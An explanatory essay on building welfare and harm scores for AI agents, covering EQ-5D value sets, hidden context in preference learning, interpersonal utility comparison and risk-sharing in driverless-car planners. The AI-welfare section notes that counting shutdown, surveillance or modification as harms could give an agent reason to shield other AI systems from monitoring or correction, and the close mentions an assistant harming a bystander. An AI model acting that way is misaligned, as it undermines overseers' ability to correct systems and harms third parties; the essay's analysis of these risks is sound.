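For *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults across the UK, 92% of them by video call. The interviews covered 102 of the 3,125 health states. Each participant valued ten, according to ISPOR's plain-language summary, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate values for all the states, including the 3,023 that no participant had valued. The worst state scores −0.567, so a year in it cancels more than half a year of full health.

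Cheng and Li (2026), in *Contemporary EQ-5D-5L reference values for adults in Scotland*, give the scores of two common health states. Slight anxiety or depression with no other problem (11112) scores 0.959, which is 0.041 below full health. Adding slight pain (11122) lowers the score by a further 0.056, to 0.903.

An earlier value set for England, published in 2018, gives the same two states values of 0.922 and 0.859. In that set, slight anxiety lowers the value by 0.078 and slight pain lowers it by 0.063. An agent that could relieve only one problem would therefore treat the pain under the 2026 set and the anxiety under the 2018 set, even though the patient's answers are the same.

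NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, assesses treatments for the health service. The values it had been using were for an older, three-level version of the questionnaire and came from interviews in the early 1990s. In its case for change, NICE argued that those values were unlikely to reflect what people now care about, and that methods for eliciting and modelling preferences had improved. It confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set, as Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, an article for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association.

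### The effect of replacing the map

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new values, keeping the treatments, costs and trial results the same. The estimated health gain rose in all 17 decisions on cancer drugs, by an average of 12.5%, and fell in all 11 decisions on treatments that improve quality of life without prolonging it, by an average of 37.5%. The other 11 treatments both improve quality of life and prolong it, and the gain rose for seven of them.

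The worst states have similar values on the two scales (−0.594 on the old and −0.567 on the new), so such large effects can't be predicted from the range alone. But almost all the values in these decisions rose, and low values rose the most, which narrowed the gaps between states. Suppose, to simplify, that a poor state of health rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and a fair one from 0.60 to 0.70. A drug that gives patients an extra year in the fair state now produces 0.70 QALYs instead of 0.60. A drug that lifts patients from the poor state to the fair one for a year now produces 0.15 instead of 0.20. If this drug costs £6,000, its cost per QALY rises from £30,000 to £40,000.

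Lamb reports that the trade association's study of 71 decisions also found that the effects varied by type of treatment and that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association's members sell those medicines, but the independent analysis found an effect in the same direction.

Biz and colleagues plotted all 243 states of the old questionnaire against their counterparts in the new one and found that some pairs of states also swapped order, so that moving from one state to the other could raise a patient's score on one scale and lower it on the other. For an agent that maximises the score, a swap is more serious than a change in size, because it turns an improvement into a harm.

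The method that NICE used in the meantime could even give a higher score to worse health. Many trials had already moved to the five-level questionnaire, so analysts statistically converted the answers to the old values. In *Transition-Level Utility Implications of the 2026 UK EQ-5D-5L Value Set*, Mumford, Candlish and colleagues checked all 12,500 ways one answer can get worse by one level while the other four stay the same. The converted score went up in 11.4% of them. The new value set produced no such cases. The calculation counts every state equally, so it doesn't show how often real patients make these moves. But an agent that optimised the converted score could earn a reward for making somebody's health slightly worse.

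### Five reasons why the values differ

It is tempting to conclude that the British public has changed its mind about health since the 1990s. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes that anxiety, depression and usual activities now carry relatively more weight, and mobility and self-care less. But it also warns that the change of questionnaire and interview method may have contributed. The three value sets differ in almost every respect:

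| | UK, three-level | England, five-level | UK, five-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles | 243 | 3,125 | 3,125 |
| Sample | UK public | 996 adults in England | 1,200 adults in the UK |
| Interviews | 1993 | 2012–2013 | 2023 |
| Task | Time trade-off | Time trade-off and choices between states | Time trade-off |
| Statistical model | Additive, with an extra deduction for any extreme problem | Hybrid of both tasks | Random-effects Tobit |
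| Worst state | −0.594 | −0.285 | −0.567 |

Only the sample and the date affect whose values the map represents. The questionnaire, the task and the model affected how researchers turned those values into numbers.

The questionnaire changes who counts as healthy. On the three-level form, somebody with slight pain has to choose between "no problems" and "some problems". Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, found that 59.6% of adults reported full health on the three-level form in 2014 and 44.6% on the five-level form in 2017. These were separate samples, so part of the difference may be a real change in health. Most of it is probably due to the form, since a real fall of 15 percentage points in three years would be remarkable.

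The values also depend on what participants are asked to do. The interviewers in 1993 used a different procedure from the current one for states worse than death. Participants in all these interviews imagined their own lives, and OHE points out that people may answer differently when asked how a health service should divide its resources. Many then prefer improving the quality of life of patients near death to prolonging their lives, whereas the new value set tends to favour drugs that prolong life.

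The old value set shows the effect of a modelling choice most clearly. It deducts 0.269 from any state with at least one extreme problem (211 of the 243 states), on top of the deduction for the problem itself. A patient's first extreme problem therefore lowers the score much more than the second. The new set's Tobit model, which allows for answers that pile up at the end of the scale, has no such extra deduction.

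Cheng and colleagues isolated part of the statistical effect by converting the answers of the same 7,169 people to the old values in two ways. The average scores differed by only 0.005, but among people with severe or extreme problems in three dimensions, they differed by 0.071, which is more than the deduction for slight pain on the new scale. The preferences, questionnaire and respondents were the same, so the conversion method explains the whole difference.

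The two five-level sets, applied to those same answers, gave average scores of 0.891 (UK) and 0.885 (England). For people who described their health as very bad, the averages were 0.243 and 0.313. Most of the gap in severe states came from pain. Both sets used the same questionnaire, so the questionnaire isn't the cause. The sets differ in sample, date, task and model, and we can't tell from the data which of these is responsible. A designer who compared two candidate maps only on the general population would conclude that they were interchangeable, and would find out later that they disagreed about the people in the worst condition.

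Cheng and colleagues caution that such differences do not show which set is more accurate, because there is no external standard to compare them with. A designer can check a thermometer against a better instrument but has none for checking the value of a state of health.

### People who live with the condition

Value sets such as NICE's rely on the public, most of whom have to imagine the states they are valuing. People who live with an illness or disability often rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. One reason is that they adapt by learning new ways of doing things, changing their goals or ceasing to notice the loss.

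For *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues had kidney patients and healthy people record their moods during their daily lives. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy participants. When asked to imagine life on dialysis, the healthy participants did not predict this. But a person can be cheerful on dialysis and still be willing to give up a great deal for working kidneys, so experience and preference theories of welfare can imply different levels of welfare for the same patient.

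The Scottish survey that Cheng and Li analysed shows a similar pattern. Respondents rated their own health that day from 0 to 100, a measure that doesn't depend on any value set. Among men aged 75 and over, 52% reported problems with mobility and 76% reported pain, compared with 28% and 57.5% of men aged 45 to 54. Yet the older men rated their health slightly higher on average, at 73.4 compared with 72.2. They may have adapted to their health problems or compared themselves with other people their age. Their lower rate of anxiety and depression (30% compared with 50%) could also explain the result.

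Researchers can build a value set from people's ratings of their own present health, as they have in Sweden. *Construct validity and responsiveness of EQ-5D-3L and EQ VAS in psoriatic arthritis* scored Swedish patients with the UK values and used the Swedish ones as a check. The reason to ask patients is that they know what the condition is like. But they may have adapted by lowering their hopes, and a score based on their ratings would then show only a small loss, which is the argument for asking the public instead.

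The choice can raise the score for one harm while lowering it for another. Suppose the public values life with a certain disability at 0.6 and the people who have it value it at 0.8. An agent that causes the disability does 0.4 units of harm a year by the public's number and 0.2 by the patients'. But if the agent lets someone who already has the disability die, the loss is 0.6 a year by the public's number and 0.8 by the patients'. Using the public's number therefore gives the agent more reason to prevent disability but less reason to protect disabled people's lives.

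A designer could let the value change over time instead of using one number for both purposes. It might start at 0.5 just after the injury and rise to 0.8 over two years. The agent would then need data on how long the person has had the condition, which an EQ-5D profile does not record.

### What the readings leave out

An EQ-5D profile leaves out many facts besides the time since the injury. A violinist and a teacher with slight pain in the left hand may both report 11121, although the pain threatens only the violinist's career. EQ-5D also has no question about sight, hearing or sleep.

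The general argument is short. Let x be the readings available to the agent and z everything else that affects the person's welfare, so that W = f(x, z). A welfare map m has only x as its input. If the designer chooses the map that makes the average squared error as small as possible, the error divides into two parts:

E[(W − m(x))²] = E[Var(W | x)] + E[(m(x) − E[W | x])²]

The last term is zero when m(x) equals E[W | x], the average welfare of people with readings x. More data and a more flexible model can bring m(x) closer to that average, but they cannot reduce the other term, which is the variation in welfare among people with the same readings. The designer can reduce that variation only by adding a reading that carries information about z.

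Cheng and colleagues describe the result of converting five-level answers to the old values as the score expected given a person's answers, age and sex. The highest possible score is 0.9885, so even somebody who reports no problems scores below full health. This is because some people who report no problems on the newer form would have reported one on the older form, and everyone with that profile gets the average.

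The best map also depends on the population. E[W | x] averages over the values of z that usually occur with x, so a map fitted to students may be wrong in a nursing home even if f is the same in both. Scores could therefore be accurate in testing and inaccurate after deployment even if every sensor works.

### When the average recommends a harmful action

A care robot might find a resident slumped in a chair with a fast pulse. It can put a hand on their shoulder, speak to them or do nothing. Most residents who look like this would welcome the touch, but one in five has a nerve condition that makes even light contact very painful, and the robot's sensors can't detect it. The table gives an invented change in welfare for each case, compared with doing nothing.

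| Action | Touch is welcome (80%) | Touch is painful (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | +5 | −10 | +2 |
| Speak | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximises average welfare chooses to touch residents, and badly hurts one in five. If half the residents had the condition, the average welfare from touching would be −2.5 and the robot would speak instead, even though the resident in front of it looked the same.

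Adding harm aversion does not help if the robot calculates harm from the average. The average change is +2, which is a gain, so the harm score is zero, and multiplying zero by a larger penalty changes nothing. The robot has to calculate the harm in each case and then take the average, which gives 0.2 × 10 = 2. With the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues, touching then scores 2 − 2λ, and the robot prefers to speak if λ is above 0.25. In general,

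E[max{0, −W}] ≥ max{0, −E[W]}

so a harm score based on predicted average welfare can understate expected harm but never overstate it.

Predicting the whole distribution of W therefore lets a robot be more careful than it could be with only the average, but it still doesn't know which kind of resident it is dealing with. The simplest way to find out is to ask. If residents answer correctly, the robot can touch those who welcome touch and speak to the others, for an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 4.3. Asking is worthwhile as long as the interruption lowers W by less than 2.3. A robot with only the average would have no reason to ask, because the average doesn't show that residents differ.

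### Hidden context in preference learning

The same problem arises when a designer learns the map from people's choices. In preference learning, people compare pairs of outcomes, and a model gives each outcome a single score so that higher-scoring outcomes are chosen more often. The hidden context here consists of facts about the person choosing that affect the choice but don't appear in the data.

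In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outcomes by a voting rule called the Borda count. An outcome's Borda count here is its chance of winning against a randomly chosen alternative. In the care robot example, residents who welcome touch rank touching first, speaking second and doing nothing last. The others rank speaking first and touching last. Touching therefore wins 80% of its comparisons, speaking 60% and doing nothing 10%.

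In this case the learned score picks the same action as the average. But if the touch caused ten times as much pain, the residents with the nerve condition would lose 100 instead of 10, and the average for touching would drop to −16, far worse than doing nothing. If everyone chose without error, all the comparisons would still come out as before, and touching would still have the highest score. Choices between outcomes that are certain show which one each person prefers, but not by how much, so preference learning can lose even the information that an average keeps. Putting different people's gains and losses on one scale is a separate difficulty.

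Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model predict a range of scores for each outcome, either as a mean and a variance or as a set of probabilities. A wide range suggests that hidden context may matter. They tested this on chatbot training data in which some people had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Using the predicted ranges made the chatbot less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

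A cautious rule could rank outcomes by a low point in the predicted range, such as the tenth percentile. If the model's range matched the residents' true gains and losses, touching would score −10 by this rule and speaking 1.5, so the robot would speak. But if only 5% of residents had the nerve condition, the tenth percentile for touching would be +5, and their losses would not affect the score. An expected-harm penalty would still count those losses, but would be smaller because fewer residents had the condition.

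If each person makes only one comparison, the distribution of choices also can't show whether people differ. When 80% choose touching over speaking, the same result could come from two groups with opposite preferences or from people who are all equally undecided and choose touching four times out of five. Asking each person several times would distinguish the two cases, because someone who finds touch painful would reject it every time.

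### Reading another agent by one's own example

Many agents can't answer questions, so a designer has to infer their condition from how they look or behave. Yoshida and Man tried this in their food-sharing experiments by removing the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "emotional expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network calculated from its energy level.

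The Possessor had access to its own energy and expression, and used them to train a decoder, a second network that estimated energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression, squared the result to estimate the Partner's drive, and added half of that estimate to its own drive, as before.

Possessors with a trained decoder learned to help. In the corridor environment, pairs survived for an average of 2,812 steps when the Possessor observed the decoded energy and its reward was coupled to that energy. They survived for 1,182 steps when the decoder had random, untrained settings. Pairs without coupling lasted about 340 steps, even when the Possessor observed the decoded energy.

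Pairs with the untrained decoder lived more than three times as long as pairs without coupling, which is surprising because the decoder's estimates should have been useless. Yoshida and Man suspect this is related to energy being continuous in that setting, since the effect did not appear in the two-state model. Whatever the cause, helpful behaviour alone is weak evidence that an agent has read its partner correctly.

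The method works because the network that produces expressions is identical in both agents. Yoshida and Man justify this by noting that animals of the same species are similar, and they did not test agents with different networks. If the networks differed so that the Partner looked 0.3 units better fed than it is, the Possessor would aim for a decoded energy of 0 and keep the true energy at −0.3. The Partner would always be short by the equivalent of three meals, but the designer would see a perfect score because the Partner's estimated drive would be zero.

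The same facial expression can reflect different states in different individuals. When a rhesus macaque bares its teeth, it is usually showing submission, although the face resembles a human smile. Parkinson's disease can stiffen a person's face so that they look calm or bored whatever they feel. A decoder trained on healthy human faces would misread both. More examples of healthy faces would not help, because the error comes from assuming that the same expression always reflects the same state.

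A designer can reduce the problem by training the decoder on the kind of agent it will be used for. This requires some independent evidence of the agent's condition, such as whether an animal's behaviour changes after a painkiller. The designer can check a simulated Partner's true energy, but the best evidence for a macaque is indirect. Biologists at least agree that a macaque can suffer, and they have a fair idea of what hurts it.

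### Recipients whose welfare is in dispute

No such agreement exists for AI systems. Cassel and colleagues note that some researchers think language models could have sentience or a form of agency that would give them welfare, while others argue that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism. If a model writes that it is struggling with a task, that reading may be evidence of a real harm on the first view, but on the second there is nobody to harm.

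This uncertainty is like the care robot's, except that it is about which theory is correct rather than about a nerve condition, and asking the model does not resolve it. The model's answer comes from the same training as its other outputs, and that training can change what the model reports about itself whether or not it changes anything that matters for its welfare. The shared mechanism that Yoshida and Man relied on is also missing, because a person's cry of distress comes from a body in trouble, while a language model learned to produce similar words from human writing.

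Even researchers who agree that a model has welfare may disagree about what harms it. Cassel and colleagues distinguish regard for another agent's experiences from regard for its preferences, but they measured both together because, they say, the two are hard to tell apart in practice. For example, an agent that shares computing time may be helping another reach its goal or sparing it an unpleasant experience.

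A harm score cannot always combine theories of welfare easily. In the study, Claude Opus 4.8 was more inclined to comfort other models than to give them practical help, while GPT-5.5 showed the opposite tendency. On a preference theory, a recipient that only wants to finish its job gains little from comfort. On an experience theory, comfort might matter more than the job. Either helper could therefore rank higher on the same record of behaviour, depending on the theory used.

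The readings that seem to influence models are no better established as signs of welfare. Claude showed more regard when the recipient expressed more distress or had more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Nobody has shown that a larger model has more welfare to lose, or that a model that expresses more distress is worse off. A designer who trained a harm score on Claude's behaviour would build both assumptions into the score.

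It is also unclear what counts as the recipient. Cassel and colleagues mention that agents working in a group may treat the whole group as themselves. Stopping one of ten running copies of a model could therefore be a death, a small reduction in a larger whole, or no loss at all. A score needs some unit to count, and running copies are easy to record, but an operator can change their number in seconds.

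These choices affect safety as well as welfare. Earlier work that Cassel and colleagues cite lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown among the things that would seem to harm an AI system that had welfare. People also use these measures to control AI systems. If a harm score counts them, an agent has a reason to shield other AI systems from monitoring, correction or shutdown.

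## Putting several agents on one scale and weighting them

Suppose a designer has an accurate utility function for every person an agent affects. If an action helps one person and harms another, the agent still has to compare the two changes, and separate utility functions don't contain enough information to make that comparison.

### Why one person's utility can't be added to another's

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern devised the standard way to get utility numbers from preferences, which uses choices between gambles. Suppose a care robot can take two residents, Mia and Tom, to the garden or to choir practice, but must keep them together. Tom likes choir best and staying in his room least. If he finds the garden exactly as good as a 40% chance of choir and a 60% chance of staying in, then the garden lies 40% of the way from his worst outcome to his best. The numbers 0, 2 and 5 for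 room, garden and choir fit this preference, but so do 0, 6 and 15, or 10, 12 and 15. If U describes somebody's preferences, so does aU + b for any positive a and any b. Tom's choices between gambles therefore let us compare his gains with each other, but not with Mia's.

Mia likes the garden best and her room least, and choir is halfway between them.

| | Garden | Choir |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | 10 | 5 |
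| Tom | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Total with Tom's numbers tripled | 16 | 20 |

A robot that adds the numbers chooses the garden. If the designer triples Tom's numbers, it chooses choir, although neither resident's preferences have changed.

Adding a constant to Tom's numbers would raise both totals equally, so the choice would not change. But it can change the choice of a robot that maximises the utility of whoever is worse off. With the original numbers, that robot chooses choir because the lower figure is 5 for choir and 2 for the garden. If Tom's numbers all go up by 10, it chooses the garden because the lower figure is still 5 for choir but is now 10 for the garden. The economist Harsanyi (2008) makes the same distinction in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Adding utilities requires that differences in utility be comparable between people, while the worst-off rule, associated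 with the philosopher John Rawls, requires that levels of utility be comparable.

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that if utilities can't be compared between people, no rule for ranking three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule would have to rank the options consistently for every possible set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's utilities for that pair, and avoid letting one person dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains which comparisons make which rules possible.

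| Rule | What must be comparable between people | Choice for Mia and Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | Differences | Garden |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Levels | Choir |
| Fewest people below zero | The zero point | Tie |
| Largest sum of utilities raised to a power r between 0 and 1 | Differences, levels and the zero point | Garden if r = ½, choir if r = ¼ |

The third rule is the least demanding. A harm score is already zero when the person has lost nothing relative to the baseline, so an agent can count how many people it harms without comparing their losses. But an agent that only counts people would treat a bruise and a death alike.

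Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues. For example, Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 that if the rule must also treat people alike, not always give priority to the best-off person, and ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect, then it must either maximise the sum (except perhaps when there are ties) or put the worst-off first and use the next worst-off to break ties.

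### Finding a common unit

One response is to give everyone's best outcome a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. Mia's numbers for the garden and the choir become 1 and 0.5, and Tom's become 0.4 and 1, so the choir wins by 1.5 to 1.4. This result depends on which outcomes the designer lists. Suppose Tom would value a visit from his daughter at 10 on his original scale. If the designer adds the visit to the list, Tom's numbers shrink to 0.2 and 0.5, and the garden wins by 1.2 to 1.0, even though his daughter isn't coming today.

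The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a moral objection to the same method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his objection with food. If a cheap diet fully satisfies one person and only caviar fully satisfies another, the method counts them as equally well off when each gets their favorite. An agent using the method would have as much reason to supply the caviar as the cheap meal, and someone who has learned to expect little would be counted as gaining nothing from being offered more.

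A designer can instead use a unit that means the same thing for everybody, such as a year in full health. In *What is the General Welfare?*, Manski (2025) admires the serious effort behind quality-adjusted life years but doubts some of their assumptions. For example, a rise in health from 0.2 to 0.4 has to be worth as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, and analysts usually add up future years without discounting them. Using this unit makes health comparable between people, but it doesn't establish that the same loss of health is equally bad for two people with different lives.

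Money is also a shared unit, but people with more of it can offer more for the same benefit. Manski discusses a review of criminal-justice research in which, because of this effect, following a cost-effectiveness analysis would mean moving police officers from poor neighbourhoods to wealthy ones.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people and draws on a unit proposed by Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. This unit measures experience directly, but it gives more weight to people who notice finer differences. If Tom can distinguish twice as many levels of comfort as Mia between a cold room and a warm one, heating the room counts twice as much for him, even though he may not benefit twice as much.

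### A judge's comparison

Harsanyi begins with an ordinary case. Someone who can't use a concert ticket considers which friend would enjoy it most, and so compares different people's utilities without any formal unit. He describes the comparison as

Uᵢ = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ)

where Aᵢ is person i's situation and Rᵢ lists the characteristics, such as upbringing and genetic make-up, that explain how they respond to it. V represents the psychological laws that connect the two, so it is the same function for everyone. A judge who knew V could put Mia and Tom on one scale.

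Nobody knows V, and Harsanyi accepts that people will sometimes estimate it badly, especially when judging someone from a very different culture. He also doubts that someone who doesn't appreciate an obscure form of abstract art can tell whether its admirers really enjoy it or deceive themselves. But he argues that a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless, and that few practical decisions depend on such hard cases. Kenneth Arrow was less optimistic. In a 1973 review that Manski cites, he argued that people with different life experiences can never have the same information, so they remain partly inaccessible to one another.

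Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an earlier method, empathetic Q-learning, in which the learning agent estimates another agent's reward as the reward it would get if the two swapped places. In Harsanyi's terms, the learning agent takes on the other agent's Aᵢ but keeps its own characteristics in place of Rᵢ. The method therefore fails when the two agents respond differently to the same situation.

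Harsanyi also tried to justify adding utilities. Greaves states the conditions of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The overall ranking of gambles and each person's own ranking must obey expected utility theory. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it must be better overall. The overall ranking then matches a sum of individual utilities, provided each person's utility function has a suitable scale. The theorem doesn't supply those scales, so it is consistent with either choice for Mia and Tom.

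Sen and John Weymark objected that utilities based on gambles may not measure welfare at all. Mia's number for choir is 5 because she would trade it for an even chance of the garden or her room. She may enjoy choir half as much as the garden, or she may enjoy it less than that and dislike gambling. Greaves replies that words such as "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to give them one. She deliberately limits her reply to the scale for a single person and leaves aside comparisons between people.

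### Caring coefficients

The caring coefficients of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues are welfare weights. One of their experiments shows how closely a weight depends on the scale of the numbers it multiplies. In the workshop simulation, two agents each have to make a box, and both need the only key. The designer keeps the first agent's coefficient for itself at 1 and varies its coefficient for the second agent.

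| Coefficient for the second agent | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting lowers the first agent's reward by another 8 and raises the second's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the coefficient exceeds 1. If the designer recorded the second agent's rewards in a unit 100 times as large, the numbers would be 100 times smaller. A coefficient of 1 would then have the effect that 0.01 has in the table, and the first agent would leave without returning the key. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge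 that different agents' rewards may lie on very different scales. They suggest that the coefficients could correct for this but say that suitable values may be hard to find.

In another simulation, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 0 for the owner, the learning agent takes the shortcut. With a coefficient of 1, it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, losing 50 itself and forcing the third agent to take the longer path. A high weight on one agent can therefore leave both the learning agent and others worse off.

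Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also vary how other agents' prospects enter the reward. As before, V is the future reward another agent can expect once the learning agent has finished, and w is the caring coefficient. E[Vᵢ] is the average of agent i's V over the different things that agent might want.

- Expected rule: Σᵢ wᵢ · E[Vᵢ]
- Worst-case rule: w · min V, taken over every V that has any chance of being correct
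- Worst-off rule: minᵢ (wᵢ · E[Vᵢ])

In a simulation where an agent has to leave a doll for others to play with, the expected rule leads it to put the doll near most of them. The worst-case rule leads it to put the doll where the longest walk any of them has to make is as short as possible. The worst-case rule can prevent rare disasters, but it ignores probability. If the designer includes a one-in-a-million possibility that somebody hates having the doll moved at all, that possibility may determine the result.

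Under the worst-off rule, weights can have the opposite of their intended effect. If two agents have expected rewards of 4 and 6, the learning agent tries to help the first. If a designer gives the first agent a weight of 2 to protect it, the figures become 8 and 6, and the learning agent tries to help the second instead. This problem doesn't arise with negative rewards, which most of these simulations use, because a weight of 2 turns −4 into −8, which is lower than −6.

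### How the driverless-car planner shares risk

The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues combines several of these rules. With Rᵢ as the risk to road user i (probability times harm), it calculates four quantities for each path:

- J_B, the average risk
- J_E, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- J_M, the greatest possible harm score raised to a power γ of at least 1
- J_R, the sum of rᵢRᵢ, where rᵢ is between 0 and 1 and measures how responsible person i is for the danger

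It then chooses among paths partly by minimising

J_Risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

The printed equation has J_B in both its first and last terms, which would cancel. The accompanying text makes clear that the last one should be J_R.

The equality term is meant to stop the planner from reducing the total by putting an exceptional risk on one person. Suppose a car has three possible paths, nobody is to blame for the danger, and the greatest possible harm is the same on each path. The table gives risks in thousandths and sets w_B and w_E to 1.

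| Path | Cyclist's risk | Car occupant's risk | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Minimising total risk alone would favour path 1. Adding the equality term ranks path 2 first, which makes the cyclist safer at the occupant's expense. But it also ranks path 3 above path 1, even though path 3 endangers the occupant without helping the cyclist.

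This can happen with any number of road users, n. Raising the lowest risk by a small amount ε increases the average risk by ε/n but reduces the average difference between people's risks by 2ε/n. The formula therefore rewards a pointless increase in the safest person's risk whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights and left the final weights to a future social consensus. A designer could avoid the problem by keeping w_E below half of w_B, or by rejecting any path that is worse for someone and better for nobody.

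Equal weights also don't give the terms equal influence. J_M uses harm without its probability, so if γ is 1, a collision with a harm score of 0.11 and a 1% chance adds 0.11 to J_M, though its risk is only 0.0011. Raising γ to 3 reduces J_M to 0.0013. The choice of γ therefore also affects how much the worst-off count.

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to people who create danger. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for this: breaking traffic rules, bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and having had room to avoid the collision, as drivers who rear-end another car usually do. They hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road because they know an automated car will stop. They concede that a car may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger. Their 2,000 simulated scenes did not test this term, because the other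 road users did not react to the car.

They say that giving J_R the same weight as J_B ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk. This requires both terms to be on the same scale, but their formula divides only J_B by the number of road users. With four road users and rᵢ = 0.5, the combined weight on a responsible person's risk would be 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the planner would gain by endangering them. Dividing J_R by the number of road users as well changes the weight to 0.25 − 0.125 = +0.125.

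### When total expected harm is the same

Adding up expected harm can also hide who bears it. In an example Beckers and colleagues take from Heidari and colleagues, one policy is certain to harm a particular person, and another gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is 1 in both cases, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. Supporters of the plain sum can answer that one person is likely to suffer either way. Manski notes that societies nevertheless accept some policies that give people equal chances and unequal results, such as random tax audits and draft lotteries.

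One proposed correction is probability weighting, which replaces each probability p with a function π(p) before adding. Its effect depends on the choice of π. Suppose n is 1,000. If π treats a chance of 1 in 1,000 as zero, the shared risk scores 0 and the certain victim scores 1, which matches the common reaction. If π exaggerates the chance to 1 in 200, the shared risk scores 5 and looks worse than the certain victim. Beckers and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to underweight rare events they know from experience and overweight those they only read about.

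Beckers and colleagues use this to resolve a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people, he claims, think one early death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They also accept five million people each taking a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy headache tablets, which suggests that they think the headaches are worse than the risk. But if a poisonous gas exposed five million people to the same risk, they would judge that worse than one early death. Beckers and colleagues explain why these judgements form a cycle by pointing out that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk from the gas.

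This explains people's reactions, but it is a poor reason for a designer to copy them. The expected number of deaths is five for both risks. In another of their examples, a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip at the speed limit and half that chance at 80% of the limit. Driving more slowly has the higher expected utility, but treating such small chances as zero makes the faster speed look better. A manufacturer that did this across a fleet would accept, on average, one extra fatal accident in every two million trips.

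Harm can also fall mainly on one group. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first policy's victims are effectively random, while the second's all belong to the same identifiable population. They propose listing the protected groups in advance and adding a fixed penalty if any group's average harm exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. If all the second policy's victims live in one neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average harm there is 0.5, compared with 0.01 overall. With a margin of 0.1, the second policy incurs the penalty and the first normally doesn't. The list can also include each person as a group, which penalises a policy that is certain to harm a particular person.

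A large enough penalty rules out any policy that harms a listed group disproportionately, as long as some other policy avoids doing so. If every available policy incurs the penalty, it cancels out and the policies are ranked by the plain sum alone. The penalty stays the same however far the harm exceeds the margin, so it gives an agent that has already crossed the margin no further reason to spread the harm.

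Beckers and colleagues argue that simply adding harms avoids a well-known problem with adding utilities. If a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs, maximising total utility would favour doing so. They say that leaving him alone harms nobody, because the default is that everyone stays in their current state of health. But the patients will die without transplants, which is worse than that default. To get the intended answer, the designer has to set the default to the expected course of each patient's illness.

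### Accurate measurements with the wrong weights

An agent can measure every change in welfare correctly and still make a community worse off. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a village with two genies, one that seeks approval and one that checks each wish for four kinds of harm: greed, ego, aggression and deceit. In one story, the villagers tell the second genie that they value honesty above all, so it grants greedy wishes that involve no deceit, and the whole village suffers. The same mathematics applies if each number stands for a person instead of a kind of harm.

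Let s be the list of weights in the score, c the weights the community would endorse, and Δ the change in each person's welfare. The score changes by s·Δ, which means multiplying each person's change by their weight and adding the results. Community welfare changes by c·Δ. Suppose that

s = (1, 0), c = (0.5, 0.87), Δ = (1, −1)

Suppose the first person gains one unit and the second loses one. The score rises by 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1, but community welfare changes by 0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × (−1) = −0.37. Both measurements are correct, but the score gives the second person no weight, just as the assistant that freed its user by trapping a bystander gave the bystander no weight.

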